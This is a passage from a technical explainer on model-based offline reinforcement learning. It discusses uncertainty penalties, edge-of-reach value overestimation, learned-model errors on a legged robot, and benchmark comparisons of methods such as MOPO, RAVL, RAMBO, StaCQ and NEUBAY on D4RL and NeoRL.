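The test used five versions of the second arm, paying 1, 30, 55, 70 or 99 per cent of the time, with 20 episodes of 100 pulls for each. When the second arm was worse, the agent without a penalty tried it briefly and so earned slightly less than the heavily penalized agent. When the second arm was better, the agent without a penalty found this out and earned more, while the heavily penalized agent stayed on the first arm.

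Suppose the second arm yields a point either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and ten pulls are enough to tell which. Trying the second arm loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 of the 50 points expected from the first if the second is worse, and gains 100 × 0.2 = 20 if it is better. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the second arm is better exceeds about 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the agent had to choose one arm for all 100 pulls. In practice ten pulls will sometimes mislead, and an arm that yields a point 55 per cent of the time is hard to tell from one that does so 50 per cent of the time.

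The result also depends on the ensemble's predictions for the second arm. Because there is no data on that arm, the predictions reflect the networks' design and random starting weights, which here happened to produce predictions on both sides of 0.5. If every network had predicted less than 0.5, the agent would have had no reason to try the arm. Ghosh and colleagues make a similar point about a driver choosing between main roads and side streets. If no recording uses a side street, they expect no improvement over the cautious policy, because the data provides no alternatives to test.

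### The theorem on coverage ratios

The bandit paper also gives a theorem that compares the two kinds of planning using two measures of coverage. For a policy and a plausible but possibly wrong model, the relevant ratio is the model's average squared error on the moves the policy would make, divided by its average squared error on the recorded moves. A high ratio means that the model is much less accurate on the policy's moves than on the recorded ones.

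The *robust coverage ratio* is the highest value, across all plausible models, of a model's error on the policy's moves divided by its error on the recorded moves. The *Bayesian coverage ratio* averages the numerator and denominator over all plausible models before dividing. Suppose one model has a probability of 0.9 and errors of 0.02 on the policy's moves and 0.01 on the recorded ones. Another has a probability of 0.1 and errors of 0.5 and 0. The second model fits the data perfectly but is badly wrong on the policy's moves, so the robust ratio is infinite. The Bayesian ratio is (0.018 + 0.05)/0.009, or about 7.6. It is never higher than the robust ratio for the same policy and models.

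The theorem applies when γ is above 0.5. It says that there is some dataset, with a set of plausible models and probabilities for them, for which the average-case policy beats the worst-case policy in the real environment, with at least some fixed probability, by more than a multiple of:

(√C_robust − √C_Bayes) / ((1 − γ)² · √N)

Here N is the number of recorded moves, and the multiple includes a logarithm. C_robust is the robust ratio of the worst-case policy. C_Bayes is the larger of the Bayesian ratios of the average-case policy and the truly best policy. If C_Bayes is larger than C_robust, the expression is negative and does not guarantee an advantage.

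This is an existence result, so it doesn't show that average-case planning does better on most datasets, or on any particular one. The proof uses a bandit much like the one in the experiment, but gives the rarely chosen arm a small share of the data, because with none the robust ratio would be infinite. The step that shows a large loss for the worst-case policy also applies to any other fixed policy learned from the same data, so the loss reflects how little information the data contains about the better arm and isn't evidence of a fault specific to caution. The experiment shows more directly why trying the second arm helps, though only in a setting where a bad pull loses at most one point.

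## Experiments that change the model or the data

It is easy to see which error misleads the agent in the corridor and the bandit, but much harder to tell a wrong model from a wrong value estimate with a simulated robot. Experimenters can separate the two by replacing one part of the training, such as the model or the dataset, and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Replacing the learned model with the true one

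If an uncertainty penalty works by keeping the policy away from model errors, a perfect model should make the penalty unnecessary. Sims and colleagues tested this by training the agent in the true simulator instead of a learned model. They kept the rest of the usual procedure, including the short rollouts, which start from recorded states and typically last one to five steps.

A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero at every step. Sims and colleagues argue that all penalty-based methods then become the same algorithm, so one set of runs can represent them all. They compared these runs with MOBILE, a leading method from 2023 whose penalty depends on how much an ensemble's estimates of a move's value differ.

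The tests used nine datasets from three simulated robots: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Scores are normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert 100. MOBILE averaged 96.7 with learned models but only 38.5 with the true simulator. On the hopper's medium-expert dataset, which combines recordings of a partly trained policy and an expert, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1. On the same kind of data for Walker2d, it fell from 115.2 to 7.7. HalfCheetah's scores, by contrast, hardly changed on two datasets and fell from 108.2 to 84.9 on the third.

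The true simulator has no errors to exploit, so the penalty must also have had another effect. The test removed model errors together with the penalty, so it doesn't show that those errors are harmless.

Sims and colleagues also gradually blended the true outcomes into the learned model's predictions on the Walker2d medium-expert data. MOPO failed as the predictions became more accurate, even though the researchers retuned its penalty weight along the way.

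The penalties fall to zero only because these simulators are deterministic. When outcomes are random, as on the slippery floor, the original MOPO would still subtract a penalty from the reward.

### Values that no update corrects

The example of the fifth room next to B showed the fault for one-step rollouts. For k-step rollouts, Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at step k but none can reach it earlier.

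In the ten-state corridor, the recordings cover states 0 to 6. A two-step rollout can start in state 6, pass through 7 and end in 8, so state 8 is edge-of-reach. The update for the move from 7 to 8 uses the value of state 8, but the imagined robot never acts there, so no update corrects that value.

The error then spreads backwards through the rollout. If the value of the last state, at step k, is wrong by ε, the updates add an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗ · ε to the value at step t. With γ = 0.99 and rollouts of five steps, an error of 30 in the last state's value adds an error of about 29 to the value four steps earlier.

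The values can also keep growing, because a neural network that raises the value of one state tends to raise the values of similar states. Suppose the network's value for an edge-of-reach state is always 5 per cent higher than its value for the state before it. Ignoring rewards, each round of updates multiplies both values by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 500 rounds, they are more than 200 million times as large as at the start.

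To check this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple environment in which each action moves a point on a plane. Rollouts start inside a small square, and the agent uses the true dynamics. A full episode has 30 steps, but the rollouts have 10. The policy improved for the first 25 rounds of training and then began to aim for places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge.

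They then repeated the training but inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This corrected the values at only 0.4 per cent of the states used in training, and the agent learned to solve the task. Because the experiment changed only the suspected cause, its result is better evidence for the explanation than the benchmark scores are. Inserting correct values isn't a practical remedy, since a designer who knew them wouldn't need to learn them.

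### Pessimism about values

The practical remedy is *Reach-Aware Value Learning*, or RAVL. It drops the penalty on model uncertainty and trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten. Each network updates towards the lowest estimate in the ensemble:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

At a state where the imagined robot often acts, the networks have learned from the same rewards and mostly agree. If their estimates run from 9.0 to 9.2, taking the minimum barely lowers the value used in the update. At an edge-of-reach state, the estimates might run from 5 to 30, and the update uses 5. RAVL also adds a training term that keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

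The table gives the normalised scores for all nine datasets. "Mixed" data contain everything that a partly trained policy experienced during its training.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
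| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

RAVL averages 93.8 with learned models and 96.0 with the true simulator, so it doesn't depend on the model being uncertain. The comparison with penalty-based methods slightly favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned one of its settings for the true simulator, while the other methods had no settings left to tune.

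Part of the benefit that earlier work credited to avoiding model errors therefore probably came from preventing value overestimation. Model uncertainty is usually higher far from the data, where most edge-of-reach states also lie, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages the policy from visiting those states. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks ranged from 0.27 to 0.49.

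The overlap also makes RAVL's success harder to interpret. If its pessimism about values also keeps the policy away from states where the model is wrong, its good scores with learned models don't prove that the model's errors were harmless. The rewards in the rollouts are better evidence of that, since they were about the same as in the true simulator.

RAVL is also a kind of state restriction, but the rollout length sets its boundary. In the corridor, two-step rollouts end in state 8. If at least one value network gives that state a low value, the robot docks at the charger in state 6. Three-step rollouts reach state 9, where the model predicts a reward of 10 and the episode ends, so the result relies on no uncorrected value and the robot drives on. If state 9 is really the top of a staircase, RAVL offers no protection, because all its value networks have learned from the same false reward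 and their estimates agree.

EDAC, a similar method without a learned model, also takes the lowest of several value estimates. It updates only on recorded moves, so it lowers the value of unfamiliar actions and works more like a state-action restriction. RAVL trains on the policy's own actions, so it can depart from the recorded ones. On HalfCheetah's medium and mixed datasets, RAVL scored 78.7 and 74.9, against 65.9 and 61.3 for EDAC.

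### How far the finding extends

Experiments by Sims and colleagues with camera images suggest that model errors matter more where models are less accurate. In these tasks, the agent has to predict a compressed version of each image, and RAVL did better with the penalty on model uncertainty than without it. RAVL averaged 37.6 with both the penalty and its own form of pessimism, compared with 35.5 for the same base algorithm with only the penalty. The scores varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

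Later work supports the short-rollout explanation but narrows the claim that a perfect model breaks every penalty-based method. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* found that, without a penalty, values exploded in short rollouts and much longer rollouts prevented this. It also notes that MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, an error in the value at the end of a 500-step rollout has little effect because that value has a weight of less than 0.01. Sims and colleagues tested only short rollouts on the benchmark, so their result may not apply to MOReL as its designers used it.

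Penalties can still help when rollouts are long. Adding a penalty to the same paper's long-rollout method raised the score on the hopper's medium dataset from 54.2 to 105.8.

To limit the errors that accumulate over long rollouts, *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) trains a model that takes a block of actions and predicts the state after the last one. With blocks of ten actions, a rollout of 100 steps needs ten predictions instead of 100. The method produced usable rollouts of over 100 steps and often outperformed earlier methods on long robotic manipulation tasks with very large datasets.

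### A robot model that had never seen a fall

On a four-legged walking robot, the problem was the model itself. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt the model used for the walking controller in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* and trained new versions on the recording released with it. The recording contains 10,000 steps of trotting on flat ground and no falls.

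Policies trained in the new models seemed to do well, with at most 0.2 per cent of their imagined episodes ending in a fall. In a physics simulator that Singh built for the test, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original system's policy. This is model exploitation, and the recording could not have prevented it because it contained no example of failure.

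The first of these models had no uncertainty penalty. Singh then trained an ensemble on the same recording and added a penalty. Of two policies trained with the penalty, one stood still and the other fell in every episode.

More data did not solve the problem. Singh trained new models on 6 million steps generated in the physics simulator, including noisy and random movements. In one of these models, the policy learned to end imagined episodes immediately, shortening them from 228 steps to 1, because the penalty for continuing was larger than any reward for walking. Singh attributes part of the failure to mistakes in the new models' design, including too little training.

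The last experiment started from the original system's model, in which policies do learn to walk. Singh trained it a little further on data from the physics simulator and saved 18 versions. All 18 predicted the simulator more accurately than the original at both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 further training steps were enough to make the model unusable for training policies. The three versions with the lowest one-step error all produced policies that failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

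The cause differs from the one Sims and colleagues found when they gave the agent a model that was right everywhere and the errors were in its value estimates. Singh's models became more accurate on recorded movements, but a policy in training tries other movements, and the error on recorded ones doesn't measure how accurate the model is on those. A better check was to run a trusted walking policy inside each model and see how well it still walked, though a team building its first model may not have such a policy.

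Singh's evidence comes from one robot with one gait, in a simulator that Singh built alone, and all 18 versions derive from a single model. It still shows that a model can improve on the measure developers usually check while becoming worse for training.

### The same data without the chance to act

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup compared an acting agent with a passive one that learned from the same stored data, using an algorithm without a learned model. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, made a similar comparison with DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on rollouts of a learned model. They used 31 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and simple video games.

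An *active* agent collected its own data and learned from it. A *passive* agent collected no data and learned from the active agent's complete dataset, which was available from the start. A *tandem* agent received the same batches of data as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its random starting weights. None of the three had an uncertainty penalty or any other restriction, so the experiment shows what can happen without one.

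In one task, the agent had to push a ball through a maze from the top left corner to the bottom right. Only the active agent succeeded. Chen and colleagues counted how many times each place on the agents' final routes appeared in the dataset. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive one and 37 for the tandem one. At one point, the passive agent's model placed the ball near the goal when the ball was still far away.

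The dataset was the same for all three, but it suited only the agent that had collected it. As in the experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, only the acting agent could correct its own policy's mistakes. Here that meant correcting the model in the places where its policy exploited an error, while the other two policies exploited different errors.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the other tasks, but not all. In some, the passive agent learned faster at first because it had recordings of successful attempts from the start. In a version of Space Invaders, it needed no help.

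### Sharing the model as well

To find out whether the model or the policy caused the gap, Chen and colleagues gave some tandem agents the active agent's model at every step of training. This removed nearly all of the gap in a task with a hopping robot, but a large gap remained in one with a four-legged robot. Passive agents that trained with a fixed copy of the active agent's final model also fell short, by amounts that varied with the task.

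The remaining gap may come from wrong values, as in the experiment with the true simulator, since the offline agents consistently predicted high returns for episodes that went badly. But the shared model may also have contributed, because the active agent had corrected it for its own policy and it could still be wrong in states that another policy visited. The experiment therefore shows that a good model for one policy may not be good enough for another, but it doesn't separate model errors from value errors as cleanly as Sims and colleagues did.

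### Expert data and exploration data

Chen and colleagues next changed the data. They split the active agent's recordings into an earlier half with many failed attempts and a later half of mostly successful ones. Passive agents that learned only from the later half did worse than those that learned from a mixture of both halves of the same total size. Their models also made larger errors when the agents were tested.

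This does not contradict the theory, whose guarantees apply to a pessimistic learner, which DreamerV3 is not. In the theory, an expert's recordings give the best possible concentrability coefficient for that expert's policy, and a learner that stays close to the expert's route needs little data about anything else. DreamerV3 is unrestricted, so it tries other routes during training, and expert recordings contain almost nothing to show that those routes are bad.

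Variety in the data mattered more than failure itself. In the ball maze, the active agent solved the task early, so its later recordings repeated nearly the same route. The earlier half alone was more varied than the mixture, and agents that used it did better.

The same reasoning suggests collecting data on purpose in unfamiliar places. Chen and colleagues trained a collecting agent with the reward:

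r = w_task · r_task + w_expl · r_disagreement

The second term is the disagreement among an ensemble's predictions, and the two weights add up to 1. The collecting agent seeks out states where the ensemble disagrees, so that later agents will encounter less disagreement, whereas MOReL uses disagreement to decide which states the agent must avoid.

When the collecting agent was rewarded only for disagreement, passive agents generally did better than the active agent that had gathered the data, and on some tasks they matched an active agent trained for the task. On hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run or a robot arm pick up an object, most of this data was irrelevant and the scores were much lower. Combining the disagreement and task rewards worked better. The best exploration weight was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for the robot arm and the ball maze, so a designer has to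 find it separately for each task.

Exploration data enlarges the covered region, which loosens a state restriction without weakening its protection. If one recording had gone through corridor E, the robot could use the corridor under almost any of the rules. This remedy only works when someone can still decide how to collect the data. A hospital relying on past records can't add unusual treatments that its doctors never tried.

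### A small amount of new experience

The last remedy let the passive agent collect some of its own data. When it did this on a fixed schedule, new steps equal to about 10 per cent of the original dataset were enough to bring its scores close to the active agent's. With 1 per cent, training became unstable on some tasks, and the agent sometimes did worse than with no new data.

Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps they ran its policy for four episodes and compared the model's error on those episodes with its error on the stored data. If the error on the new episodes was more than 1.35 times the error on the stored data, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. This agent recovered the active agent's performance with an average of 5.67 per cent new data, ranging from none on two tasks to 20 per cent on one.

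This is no longer offline reinforcement learning, because the agent acts in the environment both to collect the data and to check whether it needs any. The checks alone take 800 episodes in a run of a million steps, though Chen and colleagues note that the checks could be less frequent. They may be as unacceptable as the data collection where a failed episode means a broken robot or an injured patient.

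If 5.67 per cent more data is enough when the agent's own policy collects it, the original dataset was large enough but lacked the few states that this particular policy led to. A state restriction deals with the same gap by changing the policy to fit the data instead.

### Repairing the model with judgments

People can often tell that a prediction is wrong even when they can't supply the right data. For example, anyone who sees a model predict that a robot will pass through a wall knows the model is wrong. RENEW, a method by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, uses this knowledge by training a model on comparisons between imagined moves, and it needs no further recordings.

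For two imagined moves, the method turns the model's own probabilities into a prediction of the judge's choice:

P(first move is more realistic) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two outcomes. Suppose the robot pushes up against the wall in B, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through it into D and 0.3 to staying in B. The implied chance that a judge will find staying more realistic is then 0.3/0.9, or one third. The judge chooses staying, so training increases this chance by raising the probability of staying relative to that of passing through the wall.

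The judge must compare realism rather than success. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of two routes through a maze, one taking seven steps and the other taking three by cutting through a wall. A judge asked which route is better might pick the shorter one, and training would then reinforce the error.

RENEW starts most comparisons from states where the members of an ensemble disagree. In the ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 judgments raised the accuracy from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. When the comparisons started from states chosen evenly, the accuracy reached only 93.2 per cent with the same number of judgments. In twenty-by-twenty mazes, RENEW raised the accuracy from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent.

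Building a model from judgments alone takes far more of them. It took about a million for such a model to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. If each judgment takes a person ten seconds, 1,600 judgments take about four and a half hours, and a million take well over a year of full-time work. The method therefore makes sense for repairing an existing model, but not for replacing data.

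The effort a repair would take is also uncertain, because human judges would make mistakes that the judging program did not, and some errors are hard to see. In the setting with the most training updates, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked worse than choosing them evenly in two tasks with continuous movement, a swinging two-part arm and a car on a hill. Two predictions for such a system often differ so little that comparing them provides almost no useful information for training the model.

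Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not train an agent in the repaired models, so they did not test whether the repair leads to better policies. Singh's results are a reason for caution, since most of the 18 model versions predicted better, but agents trained in them did worse. The experiment with the true simulator is another reason, because a repair that lowers the model's uncertainty also lowers any penalty based on it. If the rollouts are short, that penalty may have been the only thing keeping the value estimates down.

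The repair is also limited by what the judge knows. Anyone can tell that a robot does not pass through walls, so judgments can remove the false route from B into D. But a judge who has never been in the building can't tell whether corridor E leads to the charger or to a locked door.

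## Benchmark comparisons of stricter and looser limits

Most published evidence on strict and loose limits comes from benchmarks, where researchers train different algorithms on the same recordings and compare their real returns. Stricter methods tend to do better when the data is narrow and comes from a competent policy, and looser ones when the data is poor or varied. But two algorithms usually differ in much more than strictness, so a gap in their scores rarely has a single explanation. The most direct measurement comes from a test that changed only the uncertainty penalty in one algorithm. For simulated walking and running robots, a small penalty hardly changed the average score, while the largest penalty reduced it by more than a quarter.

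### The datasets and the score

Most comparisons use the D4RL datasets, introduced in *D4RL* (2020). *Minari* (2026) describes a public library that now hosts 31 of these datasets, with recordings from planners, trained agents, people and imitation policies.

Twelve of the datasets are for locomotion. They pair each of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, the hopper and Walker2d) with four kinds of data. Random data comes from a policy that picks actions at random, and medium data comes from a partly trained policy. The other two kinds are mixed data, which D4RL calls medium-replay, and the medium-expert data used in the experiment with the true simulator. The datasets range from about 100,000 to 2 million steps. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and only the hopper and Walker2d episodes can end early, which happens if the robot falls.

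In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must walk to a goal in a maze and gets a reward only on arrival. A planner chose the recorded routes, so these routes keep to narrow corridors that avoid the walls. In the Adroit tasks, a robotic arm handles objects such as a pen or a hammer. Some Adroit datasets contain only 5,000 to 10,000 steps of human demonstrations.

*NeoRL* (2021) introduced a second benchmark, on the grounds that real recordings are usually limited and come from cautious policies. Its locomotion tasks use nearly the same three robots, with data from policies of low, medium and high quality. These policies vary their actions less than those that produced D4RL's data, so NeoRL's data covers less. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) notes that each task comes with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 recorded trajectories.

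Both benchmarks use the same formula for the normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

If a random policy's return is 20 and the expert's is 3,220, a return of 1,620 gives a normalized score of 50. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference experts are not optimal, and the best methods reach about 120 on Walker2d.

### Early results for a stop and a penalty

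MOReL, which stops rollouts at unknown moves, and MOPO, which subtracts a penalty, were among the first methods with a learned model to be compared on D4RL. In the scores listed in *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), MOReL averages 64.4 and MOPO 34.5 over the twelve locomotion datasets, so stopping rollouts seems to work better than subtracting a penalty.

The gap is weak evidence about stops and penalties in general, because MOPO's scores differ widely between papers. Mao and colleagues list MOPO scores that average 49.4, far behind MOReL. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists scores for a retuned version that average 70.3 on the same tasks, ahead of MOReL.

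### State restrictions against tighter and looser rules

Hepburn and colleagues compared StaCQ, which pulls the policy towards the best recorded state within reach, with several methods that keep to recorded actions. The most similar of these to StaCQ is TD3+BC, which maximises value while staying near the recorded action in each state. The comparison also included RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues introduced.

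RAMBO trains its policy on short rollouts of a deliberately pessimistic model. The model's training minimises:

λ · V(π) − (average log-probability of the recorded outcomes)

V(π) is the policy's value in the model, and λ controls the pessimism. For recorded moves, the second term keeps the predictions accurate. For other moves, mainly the first term affects the model, so training shifts its predictions towards outcomes that are bad for the policy. If no recording goes through a door, the model may predict a stairwell behind it. RAMBO can still enter uncovered states, but only if their predicted value is still good despite this pessimism.

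The table adds SCAS, Mao and colleagues' method for training a policy to return to valuable recorded states, and leaves out the random datasets.

| Dataset | TD3+BC | SCAS | StaCQ | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 48.3 | 46.6 | 57.6 | 77.6 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 44.6 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 68.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 90.7 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 93.7 |
| Hopper medium | 59.3 | 102.5 | 101.8 | 92.8 |
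| Hopper mixed | 60.9 | 101.6 | 99.1 | 96.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 98.0 | 109.7 | 111.2 | 83.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 83.7 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.9 |
| Walker2d mixed | 81.8 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 85.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110.1 | 108.4 | 114.8 | 68.3 |
| Total | 677.4 | 764.9 | 813.4 | 753.1 |

StaCQ beats TD3+BC on every dataset, as one would expect if the extra freedom to take unrecorded actions helps. The large gains on the hopper's medium and mixed data do not require that freedom, though, because SCAS matches StaCQ there while discouraging unrecorded actions at recorded states. StaCQ beats SCAS on every HalfCheetah and Walker2d dataset, but Hepburn and colleagues chose a separate base weight for StaCQ on each robot, while Mao and colleagues used the same settings for SCAS on every dataset.

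StaCQ's lead over RAMBO comes entirely from the medium-expert data, where it is 77.1 points ahead in total. On the other six datasets, RAMBO leads by 16.8 points. Medium-expert data contains very good behaviour, so a policy gains by staying close to it. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge RAMBO's weakness there and note that imitating the best tenth of the recordings can do better than offline reinforcement learning on such data. On the three random datasets, which contain little good behaviour to stay close to, RAMBO totals 73.1 and StaCQ 37.8.

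Mao and colleagues report a locomotion total of 810.1 for SCAS, which isn't comparable with StaCQ's 813.4 because the SCAS total includes the random datasets. On the nine datasets in the table, Zhang and colleagues' earlier method, which returns to typical recorded states whether or not they are valuable, totals 697.1. Considering value when choosing where to return therefore seems to matter, although SCAS also differs from the older method in other ways.

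In AntMaze, the stricter methods score clearly higher. The totals over six mazes are 410.8 for SCAS, 309.6 for StaCQ and 67.0 for RAMBO. Implicit Q-learning, which estimates values from recorded actions alone, scores 378.0 in Hepburn and colleagues' table. Rigter and colleagues suggest that methods with a learned model may be too aggressive and run into walls. The recorded routes avoid the walls, so a policy that follows them has a large advantage.

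### Why RAMBO runs faster

RAMBO's largest lead over StaCQ is on HalfCheetah medium, at 77.6 to 57.6. RAMBO's own paper, like the table above, lists 77.6 under medium data and 68.9 under mixed. The later *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reverses these two scores, and does the same for the other robots. RAMBO leads StaCQ on both HalfCheetah datasets either way.

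One explanation is that HalfCheetah has better gaits outside the data. A policy that imitates the medium recordings scores about 42, so a policy that scores 77.6 runs much faster than the recorded one. Speed is part of the robot's state, so the faster gait probably passes through states that the recordings lack. Leaving the data is also less dangerous for this robot, because a fall doesn't end the episode.

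However, RAMBO's advantage may not come only from visiting new states. In the comparison by Sims and colleagues, EDAC, which updates values only on recorded moves, scored 65.9 on the same dataset, also well above StaCQ. An agent can therefore improve much on the recorded gait without imagining uncovered states during training. StaCQ pulls the agent towards a single recorded next state, which may limit it more than a state restriction has to. Part of RAMBO's lead also comes from choosing its settings by real returns. When Rigter and colleagues chose them offline, its score fell to 71.0.

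A strict limit doesn't always keep a policy inside the data. Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 states from each of several trained policies on HalfCheetah medium-expert and plotted them beside the recorded states. SCAS stayed almost entirely within the data, while TD3+BC often entered states outside it that had very low value. Yet SCAS scored 91.7 and TD3+BC scored 90.7. Either leaving the data barely lowered TD3+BC's score, or something else lowered SCAS's score by about as much.

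### A method without a penalty

Comparing versions of one algorithm is a better way to find out what a penalty does. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* makes this comparison with NEUBAY, which applies the average-case planning from the bandit experiment to simulated robots.

NEUBAY trains 128 networks to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out moves. Each rollout starts from a recorded history and uses one of these networks throughout, so the policy trains in one possible version of the environment at a time. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during an episode which version it is in.

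The rollout continues until the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded move:

stop if U(s, a) > largest U in the dataset

Here U is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. Suppose the robot in the four-room building reaches corridor E. If U is no higher there than for the least certain recorded move, the rollout continues through the corridor without a penalty. Otherwise it ends there. NEUBAY therefore still limits how far it relies on the model, and an accurate model of E is useful only if U is low enough there.

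When a rollout stops, NEUBAY keeps the value network's estimate for the last state, so it relies on long rollouts to discount any error in that estimate. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, its longer rollouts last between 64 and 512 steps.

Rollouts this long are usable only if prediction errors stay small. NEUBAY uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the network's internal signals to a fixed size at every step. This limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the predicted state's drift grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Without layer normalisation, errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

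Giving real data more weight in training is another, softer limit, because it stops the policy from relying too much on the model. On 11 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the best setting gave real data at least half the weight.

### Where it does well

NEUBAY averages 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, against 83.6 for VIPO, the best pessimistic method in the comparison. On NeoRL it averages 64.7 to VIPO's 73.3. It is further behind on the harder tasks. In Adroit it averages 21.1, compared with 28.1 for the best pessimistic method with a learned model and 35.2 for the best without one. In AntMaze it averages 28.8, against 64.9 for the best pessimistic method with a learned model. It has the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead is statistically significant on 3 of them.

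The paper groups the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and how much the data covers. NEUBAY is among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage. On datasets with medium quality and narrow coverage, it is among the best on only 3 of 15.

This pattern fits the guarantees for pessimistic learning, which require the data to cover only one good policy. Narrow recordings of a competent policy nearly meet this requirement, but recordings of a poor policy do not.

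The grouping does not fully separate quality from coverage, though. The random datasets count as low quality, but random actions also produce varied data, and that variety may be what helps NEUBAY. "Among the best" is also a generous label, because it includes every method whose average is not significantly below the leader's. On the hopper's random data, for example, NEUBAY's score of 24.5, with a standard deviation of 28.5 over six runs, is not significantly different from the leader's 33.4.

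### Adding the penalty back

For the most direct test of the trade-off, the same paper adds an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and keeps the rest of the algorithm unchanged:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · U(s, a) / (average U in the dataset)

Setting λ = 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from the reward for an imagined move that is as uncertain as the average recorded move, and 1 from the reward for a move five times as uncertain. The Adroit and AntMaze averages below exclude tasks on which NEUBAY scores close to zero.

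| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| *Single datasets* | | | | | |
| Hopper medium | 54.2 | 52.2 | 105.8 | 74.0 | 64.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 106.4 | 96.6 | 77.9 | 93.6 | 81.9 |
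| HalfCheetah medium | 78.6 | 77.5 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 54.6 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 barely changes the average score on D4RL locomotion, but there are large changes in both directions on individual datasets. The score on the hopper medium dataset rises by 51.6 points, while the average of the other eleven falls by 4.4.

Setting λ = 0.2 nearly doubles the score on Hopper medium but lowers it by 28.5 points on Walker2d medium. The two datasets are of the same kind, each with a million steps from a partly trained policy, and both robots can fall. Part of the Walker2d loss may be chance, since its scores without a penalty had a standard deviation of 23. Even so, a designer could not have told from a description of the data which robot needed the penalty.

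The HalfCheetah row supports the idea that this robot has better gaits outside the data. The score falls steadily as the penalty rises, and at λ = 5 it is slightly below StaCQ's 57.6. Only the penalty differs between these runs, so they are better evidence than the comparison between StaCQ and RAMBO, which differ in almost every component.

More surprisingly, every penalty lowers the average on NeoRL, where one might expect the narrower data to make a penalty more helpful. Pessimistic methods still lead on this benchmark, so their advantage must depend on more than subtracting uncertainty from the reward.

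In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty cuts the average from 43.2 to 5.0, although the recordings reach the goal. According to the paper, NEUBAY fails in large mazes because rewards are rare and collisions are hard to predict. The robot often stays near its starting point because it has never found the goal in its rollouts. A penalty probably makes this worse, since it immediately lowers the reward for moving into less familiar parts of the maze, where the robot has seen no benefit.

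The test somewhat favours having no penalty, because the other settings for each dataset were the ones that had worked best at λ = 0, and a penalised agent might do better with different ones.

### Stopping earlier and forgetting more

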